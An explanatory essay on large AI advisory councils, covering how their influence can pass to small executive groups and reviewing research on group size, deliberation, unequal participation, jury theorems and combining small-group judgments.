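# Large advisory councils on AI: whether they can deliberate, and why small executive groups come to decide

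## What are AI advisory bodies, and what does it mean for one to lose its influence?

An AI advisory body is a group that a government, an international organisation or a company appoints to advise it on artificial intelligence. The appointer, called the group's *principal*, receives the advice and keeps the power to decide. These bodies may be called councils, panels, boards, expert groups or task forces. Most of their members have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Some bodies are small, but others have forty or more members, which raises the question of whether so many people can reason together or whether a few of them, or a few people elsewhere, end up deciding for the rest.

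### Advice and decision

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups that advise the executive branch. Unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise, agencies may use these committees "solely for advisory functions", and only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about their advice. European practice is much the same. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules* (2016) defines expert groups as consultative bodies that provide advice and expertise and are expected to meet more than once. After an inquiry into the system, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, said that the Commission decides how to take that advice into account.

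Unlike an advisory body, a regulator can make binding rules and punish those who break them. The UN's scientific panel on AI cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel.

A board of directors governs a company and can usually dismiss its chief executive, whereas an advisory council can only offer advice. Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington think tank, helps choose directors of the AI company Anthropic as a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which, according to Anthropic, selects members of the board. He also belongs to the national security council that Anthropic (2025) set up to help it work with the US government and its allies, but in that role he can only try to persuade the people who run the company.

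A cabinet consists of ministers, most of whom run departments, and in a parliamentary system its decisions are the government's decisions. A cabinet of thirty may have the same trouble holding a discussion as a council of thirty. We can therefore learn something from cabinets about how people talk in large groups, but much less about what happens to a council's advice afterward.

It can be hard to separate advising from deciding. *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, exempts committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act if their work is mainly "operational", meaning they make or carry out government decisions. Such a committee may come under the Act later if its work becomes mostly advisory.

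### The parts of an advisory body

*Deliberation* is discussion in which members give reasons, answer one another and may change their views before they reach a conclusion. For example, one member proposes that companies report every serious AI failure within a day. A second objects that no company will know the cause so soon, and the first then suggests a short notice after one day and a full account after thirty. Forty members who read out prepared statements in turn are not deliberating, however good the statements are.

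The *plenary* is the full membership of a body meeting together. For example, under its *Principles and Procedures*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments, takes all major decisions about its organisation and work in plenary sessions.

Between those sessions, a large body relies on its elected officers, called the *bureau*, to run it. The UN's AI panel elects two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lists 34 members in its bureau, more than many whole councils have. That bureau's terms of reference include advising the panel on its programme of work and on the conduct of its sessions (IPCC, 2018).

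A *rapporteur* is the member of a group who drafts a text for the others. When the European Commission recruited its expert group on AI, it asked applicants to be ready to take on this role occasionally. One member might then write the first draft of a chapter that dozens would later sign.

The *secretariat* is the paid staff who prepare papers, agendas and minutes. It matters who employs them. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the AI panel's secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN's stated rule is that they support the panel's scientific work without directing it. The Commission itself provided secretarial services for its expert group. In the United States, a federal official must call or approve every advisory committee meeting and attend it. The official must also approve the agenda, unless the committee advises the President.

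An *executive group* is a small set of people, inside or outside an advisory body, who in practice decide its business or replace it. For example, a chair, a rapporteur and one official might fix the wording of a report the evening before forty members receive it. The definition depends on what people do, whatever their committee is called. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a formal Executive Committee, made up of its chair, its vice-chairs and the co-chairs of its main working parts. The IPCC says this committee helps carry out the panel's programme in line with the panel's decisions and the bureau's advice. It would count as an executive group here only if it also decided things that the panel then merely confirmed.

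### Why the bodies grow

Few institutions plan to appoint fifty advisers. In March 2018 the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* for its AI expert group allowed for "up to 30 members". By June the Commission had appointed 52 from nearly 500 applicants, according to its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

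Part of the pressure comes from rules about balance. The U.S. Code calls for membership that is "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions to be performed, and federal regulations direct agencies to consider which groups their committee's recommendations might affect. The Commission's 2016 rules add balance of geography, expertise and areas of interest, and set a medium-term aim of at least 40% of each gender in every group. For the AI panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) required balance of geography and gender, a spread of disciplines and levels of technological development, and no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

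A body of ten could be well balanced by region, background and gender taken separately, because one person can be a woman, an engineer and a Kenyan all at once. Such a body would need many more members if each combination had to have its own seat. The UN divides the world into five regions, and its panel draws members from universities, companies, civil society and the technical community. One man and one woman for each pairing of region and background would make forty people. Councils grow because people who want a seat do not accept somebody else as their representative. A trade union will not regard a consumer group as its voice merely because both belong to civil society, and a small country may object to being represented by a larger neighbour.

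A broad membership also gives a council legitimacy, meaning here that people who took no part are readier to accept the result. Mariya Gabriel, the EU commissioner responsible in 2018, called it "essential to involve all actors". The UN similarly argues that having members from every region on its own panel gives governments with little AI expertise of their own a fairer footing in negotiations. More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's forty seats. Even forty seats leave most of the UN's 193 member states without a national on the panel, so a principal that wants to please everyone has a reason to keep adding members.

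Adding one more member also seems to have little downside for the person who appoints them. Members of the Commission's group worked unpaid, apart from travel and subsistence, and so do members of the US President's science council. Turning down a well-known applicant or an important lobby does immediate political damage, while any harm to the group's discussions comes later and falls on its members. Mergers also tend to make groups larger. Under the Commission's rules, departments should try to combine narrow groups in one policy area into a single group with a wider task.

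Some rules also limit the number and size of committees. An American agency that wants a new committee of its own must now show that the committee is essential to its business, list the expected costs and number of members, and explain why it cannot get the advice elsewhere. A principal can also cap a council's membership. *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, the White House order that re-established the science council in January 2025, sets the limit at 24. By late March 2026 the President had named 13 members from outside government (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*), and two officials also serve as co-chairs.

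### Sizes and powers

| Body | Year | Members | Appointed by | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | 2018 | 52 | European Commission | Recommendations and proposed ethics guidelines, which do not bind the Commission |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Created 2025, appointed 2026 | 40 | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A yearly summary report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
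| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (AI is one part of its remit) | Created 2025, first members named 2026 | Up to 24; 13 named in March 2026, plus two official co-chairs | US President | Advice to the President |
| Anthropic National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council | 2025 | 11 at launch, with more promised | Anthropic | Advice and help; no stated power to decide |

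The largest of these bodies has nearly five times as many members as the smallest had at its launch, but their formal powers hardly differ. If one has more influence than another, the reason must be who listens to it, how well it works, or what its principal originally wanted from it.

### What an advisory body can lose

None of these bodies ever had the final decision, but an advisory body can lose its influence over that decision, meaning the difference its advice makes to what the principal does. Influence is harder to observe than a vote. A principal that adopts a recommendation may have intended to do the same thing all along, in which case the match between advice and policy shows only agreement. The European Commission has described its expert group's work as central to its approach to AI, but this is the principal's own account and does not show what the Commission would have done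 without the group.

*Displacement* occurs when real influence passes from a plenary to an executive group, though the plenary may continue to meet. It takes four forms. In two of them, the pre-meeting and delegation, influence usually moves to a few people within the body, and the principal may give the body's report as much weight as before. In the other two, bypass and replacement, influence leaves the body entirely.

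In a **pre-meeting**, a few members meet before the plenary and agree on what it will conclude. Some preparation of this sort is harmless and probably unavoidable. The US regulations allow members to gather in private to collect information, do research or analyse the issues, provided that they do not deliberate. That limit is sensible but hard to enforce, because preparatory meetings need not be announced or open to the public. A convincing case that a pre-meeting decided the outcome needs both proof from diaries, emails or interviews that it took place and what its members agreed, and a comparison of the draft that went into the plenary with the text that came out. An unchanged draft alone proves little, because the other members may have been persuaded or may have sent in their objections before the plenary.

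**Delegation** transfers influence by rule, when the plenary or the principal formally gives a task to a smaller group. The written terms of reference show that the task was delegated, but how much influence went with it depends on what the plenary does when the work comes back. The US rules provide a test. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee is generally exempt from the open-meeting requirements, but it becomes subject to them if it advises officials directly or if the parent will adopt its recommendations "without further deliberations". In either case, the real discussion has moved to the subcommittee. To see whether the plenary still deliberated, one can check the minutes for reopened questions, amendments and dissent. The Commission's AI group, for example, was to work by consensus, but members who lost a vote or abstained could attach their reasons to the final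 text. Delegation can also let in outsiders, since the Commission could appoint people from a reserve list to the group's sub-groups.

**Bypass** occurs when the principal takes advice from other people instead of the body, or decides before the body has reported. Nothing in the US rules prevents this. The Act does not cover meetings at which officials seek individual opinions, or meetings with small groups of experts who do not meet regularly or make collective recommendations, so an official with a council of twenty-four members may still consult five friends. Dates are often the best evidence of bypass, since a policy that was final in May could not have drawn on a report delivered in June. Official calendars and the sources acknowledged in a policy document also help. For committees that advise the President, there should be a further record, because the President or a delegate must send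 Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year of a public report. Bypass is easy to confuse with rejection, in which the principal considers the advice and then refuses it. A reasoned refusal is some evidence that the principal considered the advice.

**Abolition or replacement.** The principal closes the body, lets it lapse or puts another in its place. This is usually on public record, in an order, an expired charter or a new list of names. But endings are routine, so a closure alone does not show that a body has been displaced. US advisory committees expire after two years unless the President or an agency renews them or a statute provides otherwise. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of its AI panel at a review due in 2027, although the panel's members serve until February 2029, by Minkara's account for the UN's Washington office. The US regulations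 distinguish a committee that has fulfilled its purpose from one that is no longer carrying it out. If the questions the body dealt with are still open, and a handful of people now advise on them where forty did before, influence has passed to an executive group. If the questions are closed, the body may simply have finished its work.

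## What happens to a discussion as the group grows?

In a formal meeting one person speaks at a time, so the members have to share the time available. If a council of forty meets for two hours and divides the time equally, each member can speak for three minutes and must listen for the other 117. Members get even less time to speak if the chair talks or someone presents a paper.

Members need more than one turn each to deliberate, because they have to answer one another. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could do so. Each member has *n* − 1 possible partners, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Doubling the size of a group therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

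| Members | Equal share of a two-hour meeting | Pairs who could answer one another |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 minutes | 10 |
| 10 | 12 minutes | 45 |
| 40 | 3 minutes | 780 |
| 52 | 2 minutes 18 seconds | 1,326 |

If every pair in a group exchanged views for thirty seconds, one pair at a time, five people would finish in five minutes and ten in under twenty-five, but forty would need six and a half hours. Real meetings don't work this way, and they don't need to, since a good answer to one member may satisfy ten others who had the same worry. Still, most pairs in a large council will never exchange a word in plenary. How much that matters depends on what members learn from listening.

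When a conversation at a party gets too large, people split into smaller groups. In *Seeing eye to eye*, a review of their research on work groups at Edinburgh and Glasgow, Carletta, Anderson and Garrod (2002) cite observations that free conversations tend to divide once they reach about five people. A plenary has to remain a single conversation, so people who would have started a second one listen instead.

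### Groups of five and groups of ten

Fay, Garrod and Carletta, in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (2000), randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Everyone read a page about a journalism student with an excellent record who had copied part of his final-year thesis. They then each ranked 13 issues by importance to the case, including the extent of the copying, the student's reasons for cheating and the university's responsibility to students who had not cheated. Each group sat around a table and discussed the case for about twenty minutes as if it were a university committee. Afterwards the members separated and ranked the issues again, this time according to what the group had said and agreed.

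If two members produced similar rankings at the end, they had left with a similar understanding of the meeting. The researchers compared each member's final ranking with those of people who had often spoken just before or after that member, and of people who had seldom done so. They also compared it with those of the most talkative and fifth most talkative people in the group. Even before the meeting, members tended to agree with the people they would talk to most and with whoever would talk most, so the researchers used the first set of rankings to correct for this.

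In the groups of five, members agreed most with the people they had talked to, and the most talkative person had no special influence. In the groups of ten, talking to someone made no difference to how much members agreed with them. Members' accounts of the meeting were closer to the dominant speaker's than to the fifth-ranked speaker's.

In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *The Effect of Group Size Upon Influence and Process in Group Communication* (Fay, 2000), the dominant speaker influenced the group's understanding of the meeting but was far from dictating it. In one analysis, the scores for groups of ten work out to a correlation of about 0.77 with the dominant speaker's ranking and 0.68 with the fifth-ranked speaker's. In groups of five, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.76. Some of the gap in the larger groups existed before anyone spoke. A reliable difference remained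 after Fay allowed for that, but not when he treated each group, instead of each person, as a single observation.

Fay also asked members for their own opinions after the discussion. In the groups of ten, these too were closer to the dominant speaker's view. That makes the finding more serious for a council, because members who misremember what the meeting agreed can check the minutes, but doing so would not undo a shift in their own opinions.

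Transcripts of the discussions show how the two sizes differed.

| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that another speaker interrupted | 31% | 25% |
| Average words per turn | 16.8 | 22.0 |
| Three-turn sequences in which the first speaker replied to the second | 42.2% | 29.4% |
| The same sequences expected by chance | 17% | 12% |
| Members who never spoke | 0 of 50 | 9 of 100 |

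Back-and-forth exchanges matter most for deliberation because they let people test whether a claim survives an objection. They were more common in the groups of five, even after the researchers subtracted the number expected by chance. Interruptions can serve a similar purpose, since a listener who breaks in may be checking a point before the speaker builds on it. But the difference in interruptions is weaker evidence, because it was not statistically reliable when Fay compared the discussions group by group.

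Members of the larger groups also strayed from the subject more. Fay coded each turn by the issue it dealt with and found that 72.5% of changes of speaker in groups of five kept to the same issue, compared with 66.5% in groups of ten. He suggests that with more people competing to speak, a member often has to hold a remark until the conversation has moved on.

Longer turns also have an advantage. Speakers who may not get another turn have reason to make their point complete. In one group of five, a student opened by saying only that she had put Martin's reasons on her list. In a group of ten, a student raised the same issue and suggested what the reasons might have been, including insecurity and a wish to be sure of a first-class degree.

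Fay and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether speakers were adapting to the size of their audience, or whether people in small groups simply stop listening to conversations they are not part of. They played recordings of the discussions to 100 new participants, each of whom heard one group of five and one group of ten, then ranked the issues as they thought each group had. If inattention had been the cause, these outsiders should have followed both sizes equally well, since they had nothing to do but listen. Instead, they agreed with one another more about what the groups of ten had concluded, and they sided with the dominant speaker only in those groups. Speakers in groups of ten were addressing the whole group, whereas those in groups of five were talking to a partner in a way that outsiders found hard to follow.

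A council needs some statements addressed to the whole room, because they are easier for thirty-nine colleagues and the minute-taker to follow. But they are a poor way to discover a speaker's mistakes, because nobody interrupts with a question. Fay and colleagues conclude that small groups are better for taking account of a range of opinions and large ones for spreading the opinion of a leader.

The participants were students with no stake in the result who talked for twenty minutes without a chair, whereas a council's members have months, written drafts and reputations to protect. The experiment also stopped at ten people, so applying it to forty is an extrapolation, although larger groups do have a worse shortage of time and more silent pairs. Most importantly, the researchers measured what members believed the group had agreed, not the quality of its conclusion. Ten people who follow a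 well-informed dominant speaker may reach a better answer than five who talk freely and know little.

### How unevenly people talk

The finding that a few people do most of the talking is much older. Around 1950 the Harvard psychologist Robert Freed Bales hired students to discuss ambiguous problems while trained observers recorded who made each remark, whom it addressed and what it contained, according to *Comment on "The Distribution of Participation in Group Discussions"* (1971). Bales and his colleagues reported in 1951 that as groups grew, a larger proportion of members spoke less than an equal share. Stephan and Mishler found in 1952 that when members are ranked by how much they say, the amount falls roughly exponentially down the ranking. Fay and colleagues note that in groups of ten or more, the top four or five speakers do most of the talking.

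An exponential decline means that each person talks for a fixed fraction of the time taken by the person ranked just above. If the top speaker's share is *p* and the fraction is *r*, the speaker ranked *k* has a share of *p* × *r*^(*k* − 1). With an illustrative value of four-fifths for *r*, the top four people in a group of ten would do about 66% of the talking and the quietest about 3%. In a two-hour meeting of forty people, the top ten would take 89% of the time, leaving the other thirty an average of 26 seconds each.

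Real groups do not follow this curve exactly. Kadane, Lewis and Ramage (1968), in *Stochastic Theories of Participation*, tested several mathematical models of participation and rejected most of the more restrictive ones. Tsai (1977), in *Hierarchical structure of participation in natural groups*, ran a test more relevant to councils, using the minutes of the UN's Economic and Social Council to count how often delegates spoke. The exponential model failed the statistical test there too, but Tsai judged that it did fairly well for a model with one parameter. The steep decline therefore appears among diplomats as well as students, though the formula is only approximate.

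*How unequal is unequal?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of participation among schoolchildren, reviews earlier research and concludes that the relation between group size and inequality depends on the setting and on how researchers measure inequality. For example, the highest possible value of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, changes with the number of people in the group, so raw scores for groups of five and forty are not comparable.

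In Fay's data, the effect of group size depends on the measure. On an index of how equally members shared the words, where 1 means perfect equality, groups of five scored 0.93 and groups of ten 0.91, a difference that could easily be chance. On an index of how freely different members followed one another in the conversation, groups of five scored 0.43 and groups of ten only 0.29. When Fay counted only the five who talked most in each group of ten, the larger groups' score rose to 0.44, which means that a group of ten contained a free discussion among about five people while the others listened.

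*Assessing the quality of deliberative stakeholder consultations involving allied health professionals* (Rahimzadeh, Longo and colleagues, 2021) found no correlation between group size and unequal turn-taking. The study analysed six facilitated consultations in Canadian children's hospitals, each with between 3 and 14 health professionals. One person took more than 40% of the turns in a group of ten, and one person spoke more than 40% of the words in a group of four. But six meetings are too few to rule out a link, and a fixed 40% threshold can miss a dominant speaker in a larger group. The threshold is less than twice an equal share in a group of four, but nearly six times an equal share in a group of 14.

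The professionals nonetheless gave their meetings median scores of 9 to 10 out of 10 for fairness, including the meetings that one person had dominated. Council members' satisfaction is therefore not proof that they all took part. Their impressions of who was influential may be just as unreliable. In *Consensus-building conversation leads to neural alignment*, groups discussed film clips and agreed on an explanation of them. Participants rated those who spoke more as more influential, and people seen as high in status spoke more. But perceived status had a very slight negative correlation (−0.05) with a measure of influence based on brain activity. Fay avoided this problem by comparing members' rankings instead of asking them who had persuaded them.

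Uneven talk also seems to be partly a habit that a group forms. In *Collaboration Signatures*, Zhu, Mysore and Sarrafzadeh (2026) analysed transcripts of 45,426 online meetings at a large technology company and linked those that continued the same work. Some of the longer-running collaborations consistently shared speaking time less equally than others, and about 39% of this stable variation could not be predicted from the members' behaviour elsewhere or from the subject. Each collaboration's way of working began to show within its first few meetings. Half of the meetings had four participants or fewer, so the findings may not apply to a large council, but a chair who wants quieter members to speak should probably encourage them from the first session.

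### Whether a chair, a queue or written comments can help

A good chair may not solve the problem. The best field evidence comes from 21 meetings of four to ten people at four British manufacturing companies. Carletta and colleagues report that where one person had authority over the others, the meeting became a series of conversations between that person and individual subordinates, whatever its size. In teams whose members shared authority, small meetings were much more equal, and every member started conversations. But in team meetings of more than about eight people, one member came to mediate the discussion even without an official manager.

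Carletta and colleagues later recorded three groups of six people, three of seven and three of eight, and found that the length of speaking turns changed suddenly between seven and eight. Nine groups are too few to establish a threshold, and the larger company meetings mostly had a boss, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of rank. Still, both results suggest that a council of forty is well past the size at which conversation flows freely on its own.

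How a discussion goes depends heavily on what kind of chair the group has. A traditional chair is often a senior person with an interest in the outcome, while a facilitator stays neutral on the subject and tries to draw out quiet members. In a thesis based on the same company meetings, Fay argues that facilitation produces more equal participation and freer exchange than traditional chairing. But the facilitated groups were also the ones whose members shared authority, which may explain part of the difference.

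Fay then saw facilitators struggle in four meetings that the computer company ICL ran for senior bankers. Each meeting had seven or eight participants and a professional facilitator. In one, two of the eight bankers never spoke, and in another, a single banker took part in nearly every exchange. In each of the first three meetings, only 5 of the 28 possible pairs talked to each other regularly, and in the fourth, 7 of 21 did. In a facilitated meeting of six people at one of the manufacturing companies, 7 of 15 pairs talked regularly. Fay blamed the size of the banking groups for the lower interaction. That is plausible, but the bankers were also strangers to one another and had a different task.

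Having everything pass through the chair can be useful. In experiments from the 1950s, people sat in separate cubicles and passed messages through slots in the walls. Groups that sent every message through one central person solved simple problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but groups whose members could all write to each other did better on complex ones. Fay warns that these tasks had little in common with real work. Even so, a firm chair probably helps a council approve its minutes but hinders it in deciding how dangerous a new AI model is.

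A speaking order is easier to enforce than good facilitation. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford video platform that more than 30,000 people had used by 2025. The platform places participants in a queue, limits the length of each turn and privately prompts quiet participants. A randomised trial in Finland compared the platform, used without a human moderator, with human-moderated discussions held in person and by ordinary video call. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Software can apparently take over much of a moderator's work, but the trial did not include unmoderated discussions, so it cannot show how much the queue itself achieved. Platform users also did not have to agree on a text, whereas council members do.

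The platform's designers also recommend rooms of 8 to 15 people instead of one very large conversation, because each person gets so little time in a plenary. A council that uses a speaking queue instead of separate tables shares out the time but keeps everyone in one large conversation. If twelve members are waiting and each takes three minutes, anyone who joins the queue to answer the current speaker will wait more than half an hour. Unless the chair lets people reply out of turn, the queue that gives everyone a turn will also break up the exchanges in which members test one another's reasons.

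Showing people how much they talk has had limited success. Hu and colleagues describe a table with coloured lights that displayed each person's share of the speaking time. It made users more aware of the imbalance, but participation became significantly more balanced only among those who already thought balance important. The members a chair most needs to restrain may therefore be the least likely to respond to such a display.

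Meeting online can increase the influence of rank. Carletta and colleagues summarise a study of ten meetings at a British telecommunications company, in which the most senior person said about twice as many words as the average participant in face-to-face meetings and about four times as many in audio conferences. The sample was small and the difference was only marginally significant. In another of their studies, several people at one site shared one connection, and whoever sat at the keyboard did most of the talking to the other site about the task. A council that allows remote attendance should therefore give each member a separate connection.

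Written comments let forty people contribute at once instead of one at a time, but some people are still more prominent than others. *Use of the Bales model for analysis of small group communications*, which compares text-based computer conferences with earlier findings on face-to-face groups, reports that the people who sent the most messages also tended to receive the most. However, the least active members directed a smaller share of their messages to the most active ones than in face-to-face groups, so the dominant participants attracted less of the attention.

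That study covered discussions held entirely in writing, not comments collected before a meeting. Collecting comments in advance should at least put a quiet member's objection on paper before a dominant speaker begins, and it leaves more of the meeting for replies. But if forty members each send two pages, somebody must reduce eighty pages to a list of points that the full council can discuss in two hours, and that person decides which objections the others will hear.

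## Can a large group judge well without one general discussion?

A large council doesn't have to do all its thinking in one conversation. Forty members can vote without talking, write down separate estimates or meet at small tables, and somebody can then combine the results. These methods avoid the shortage of speaking time, and forty people judge some questions better than five do.

### The case for numbers

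In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the first *jury theorem*, a mathematical result about how a group's accuracy depends on its size. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, only one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Members make mistakes independently, so learning that one of them is wrong tells us nothing about the rest. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right (comparing odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

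If each of *n* members is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from *n*. With five members who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, that four are right 25.9%, and that all five are right 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 41 such members, adding up the chances for 21 or more gives about 90%. Their majority vote, taken without any discussion, would be right more often than an expert who is right 85% of the time.

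This depends heavily on members judging independently. Suppose that on half of all questions every member relies on the same source, perhaps a company's report on its own AI model, and that the source is right 60% of the time. On those questions everyone votes the same way, so the group is right 60% of the time whatever its size. On the other questions it does as well as before. Overall, a group of five is now right about 64% of the time and a group of 41 about 75%, and adding more members could never raise the figure above 80%.

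The group does even worse if each member separately copies the source half the time, because the source then affects every question. Each member has an 80% chance of being right when the source is right, but only a 30% chance when it is wrong. The majority in a group of 41 will almost always follow the source, even when it is wrong.

| Members, each right 60% of the time | Independent mistakes | All rely on one source for half the questions | Each separately copies one source half the time |
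|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 64% | 63% |
| 41 | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Limit as the group grows | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The source could also be a person. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a classic model from 1989 in which members sometimes copy an opinion leader. When the leader is wrong, a member is right only by judging independently and correctly. If members are right 60% of the time on their own, the chance of this falls below one half once they copy the leader more than one time in six. In a large group, the majority will then usually repeat the leader's mistake. A plenary may create such a leader, since members of Fay, Garrod and Carletta's groups of ten moved toward the dominant speaker's view.

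A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but it does not make their mistakes independent, because they may have read the same reports or trained in the same methods. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, write that members share the same evidence in arguably all courtrooms and in many expert panels. A bigger panel can interpret that evidence more reliably, but if the evidence is misleading, most of its members will be misled. Such a council would gain more from a new source of evidence than from ten new members who have read the same reports.

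New members can even make a group less accurate. Three people who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority about 78% of the time. Add two who are right 55% of the time, and the figure falls to 75%, although both newcomers are right more often than wrong. Whoever appoints the members seldom knows these percentages, which is one argument for a broad membership. *Jury Theorems* points out that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, might mislead, and that excluding people on that basis could make the group worse.

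The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer. Whether a model can break into a bank's computers is a question of fact, but how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster medical research is partly a question of values. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. According to *Jury Theorems*, the more practical difficulty in politics is that the question is often ambiguous. If a council votes on whether a model is "safe", some members may be thinking of its ordinary users and others of a terrorist, so their votes don't answer a single question that the majority could get right.

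### Why members may not do the reading

Condorcet treated each member's accuracy as fixed, but people are more accurate when they prepare. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, showed that jurors have less reason to pay attention as the jury grows. Everybody benefits from a correct verdict, but following the evidence takes each juror effort, so jurors are tempted to *free-ride* by relying on the others to do it. A larger jury may therefore decide worse than a smaller one.

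An extra attentive juror can change the verdict only if the other attentive jurors are evenly split. *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Bag, Levine and Spencer, 2005) gives an example in which an attentive juror reads the evidence correctly 75% of the time, and attention is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by at least 10 percentage points. By the paper's formula, if all the others are attentive, a third juror's attention adds about 9 points, a fifth juror's about 5 and a forty-first juror's about a hundredth of a point.

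Jurors who all reason this way will pay attention only some of the time. Mukhopadhaya assumed that a jury in which nobody pays attention is certain to fail, and on that assumption accuracy in the example peaks at three jurors. If that jury tosses a coin instead, accuracy falls steadily as the jury grows from one member to twelve. Bag and colleagues also found stable outcomes in which a few jurors share the work and the rest never pay attention. Extra members then neither help nor harm accuracy. Many councils probably work like this, with a handful of members who read the papers and others who trust their judgment.

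The voting rule also affects how much members prepare. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, found that requiring a large majority or unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member can get sufficiently accurate information. This is likely because well-informed people tend to agree, so a single vote may still tip the result. When information is poor, somebody will nearly always object, and then no other member's vote matters. A council that insists on consensus about a poorly understood risk may therefore give its members little reason to study it.

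Even when members can talk before they decide, there is a limit to how large a group should be. *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2004) found that, with the best possible arrangement for sharing costly information, the groups that decided best were still limited in size. A group can also be too small, and *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) concludes that a committee should never consist of one person.

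Members who contribute no information can still help protect a committee from bribery. *A Capture Theory of Committees* models an advisory committee whose members an interested party can bribe. When information is costly, only one member becomes informed, but the principal still does best to appoint uninformed members too, because they make the committee more expensive to bribe. This is a reasonable argument for having more than a few advisers on an industry as rich as AI, though it doesn't depend on the extra advisers contributing ideas.

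All of these results come from models, most of which assume that members care only about the decision and their own effort. Real council members also have reputations, employers with a stake in the outcome and, often, a fascination with the subject. A member who has to present a chapter under her own name has a reason to prepare that the models leave out. But a member whose only task is to approve a 200-page draft along with 39 others is close to the juror in Mukhopadhaya's model.

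### Averaging the answers of small groups

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on combining small discussions, held at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in September 2015. Working alone, 5,180 people in the audience first answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, while a sixth person wrote the answers down without taking part. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

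The average of the whole crowd's first answers had an error 52% smaller than that of individual answers, an effect known as the "wisdom of crowds". The average of just four group answers, which represented twenty people, had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. A single group was no more accurate than the average of five people who had not discussed the question, and two groups were no more accurate than ten such people, but an advantage appeared when the answers of three groups were averaged.

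A second try alone does not explain the improvement, because people's revised answers to questions they never discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The groups also did not seem to be following a simple rule. Navajas and colleagues tested seven, including taking the middle answer and trusting the most confident member, and all of them produced worse answers than the groups gave. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory, the 100 students who took part rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done.

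Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart from one another. Because the groups had not talked to each other, their mistakes could partly cancel out in the average. The groups were independent of one another in the way Condorcet assumed individual people to be. The average of five people's revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the entire auditorium's first answers.

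For a council, the main gap in this evidence is that nobody held a single discussion among twenty people. The experiment shows that talking in small groups and then averaging beats not talking at all, but not how much worse a discussion among the whole group would have been. The participants also had no stake in the answers, and only 280 of a possible 946 groups had complete data. Above all, the questions had known numerical answers. A council could use the method to estimate the cost of a testing programme or the chance of a serious accident within five years, but it could not average a paragraph for licensing AI developers with one against.

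### Small tables and a plenary

Citizens' assemblies use a similar division for questions that have no numerical answer. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a typical large assembly as about 100 people deliberating over about 20 days. The organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among those who accept so that the final group matches the country in characteristics such as age and gender. Members first learn about the subject from experts, then discuss it and make recommendations to policymakers.

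A deliberative poll is usually much shorter and does not ask for a common recommendation. The political scientist James Fishkin introduced the method in the 1990s. As Gelauff and colleagues describe it, a random sample of people read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with neutral facilitators, and question experts. The organisers poll everyone before and after. Participants argue in the small groups, and the plenary is for answers everyone needs to hear. On the Stanford platform, software can now group similar questions from all the small groups so that the expert panel can take them up within minutes.

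Small groups help people who dislike speaking in front of a crowd. *Community Engagement for Big Epidemiology* (McWhirter, Critchley and colleagues, 2014) describes a meeting of 25 Tasmanians who spent two weekends discussing a proposed biobank, a store of tissue and health data for research. Groups of eight to ten talked first and then passed their ideas to the full meeting. Participants who were reluctant to speak in the full meeting were comfortable in the small groups. The organisers used electronic voting to find the points on which people still disagreed, so the full meeting could concentrate on those. All but two participants accepted that donors could give one broad consent to future research.

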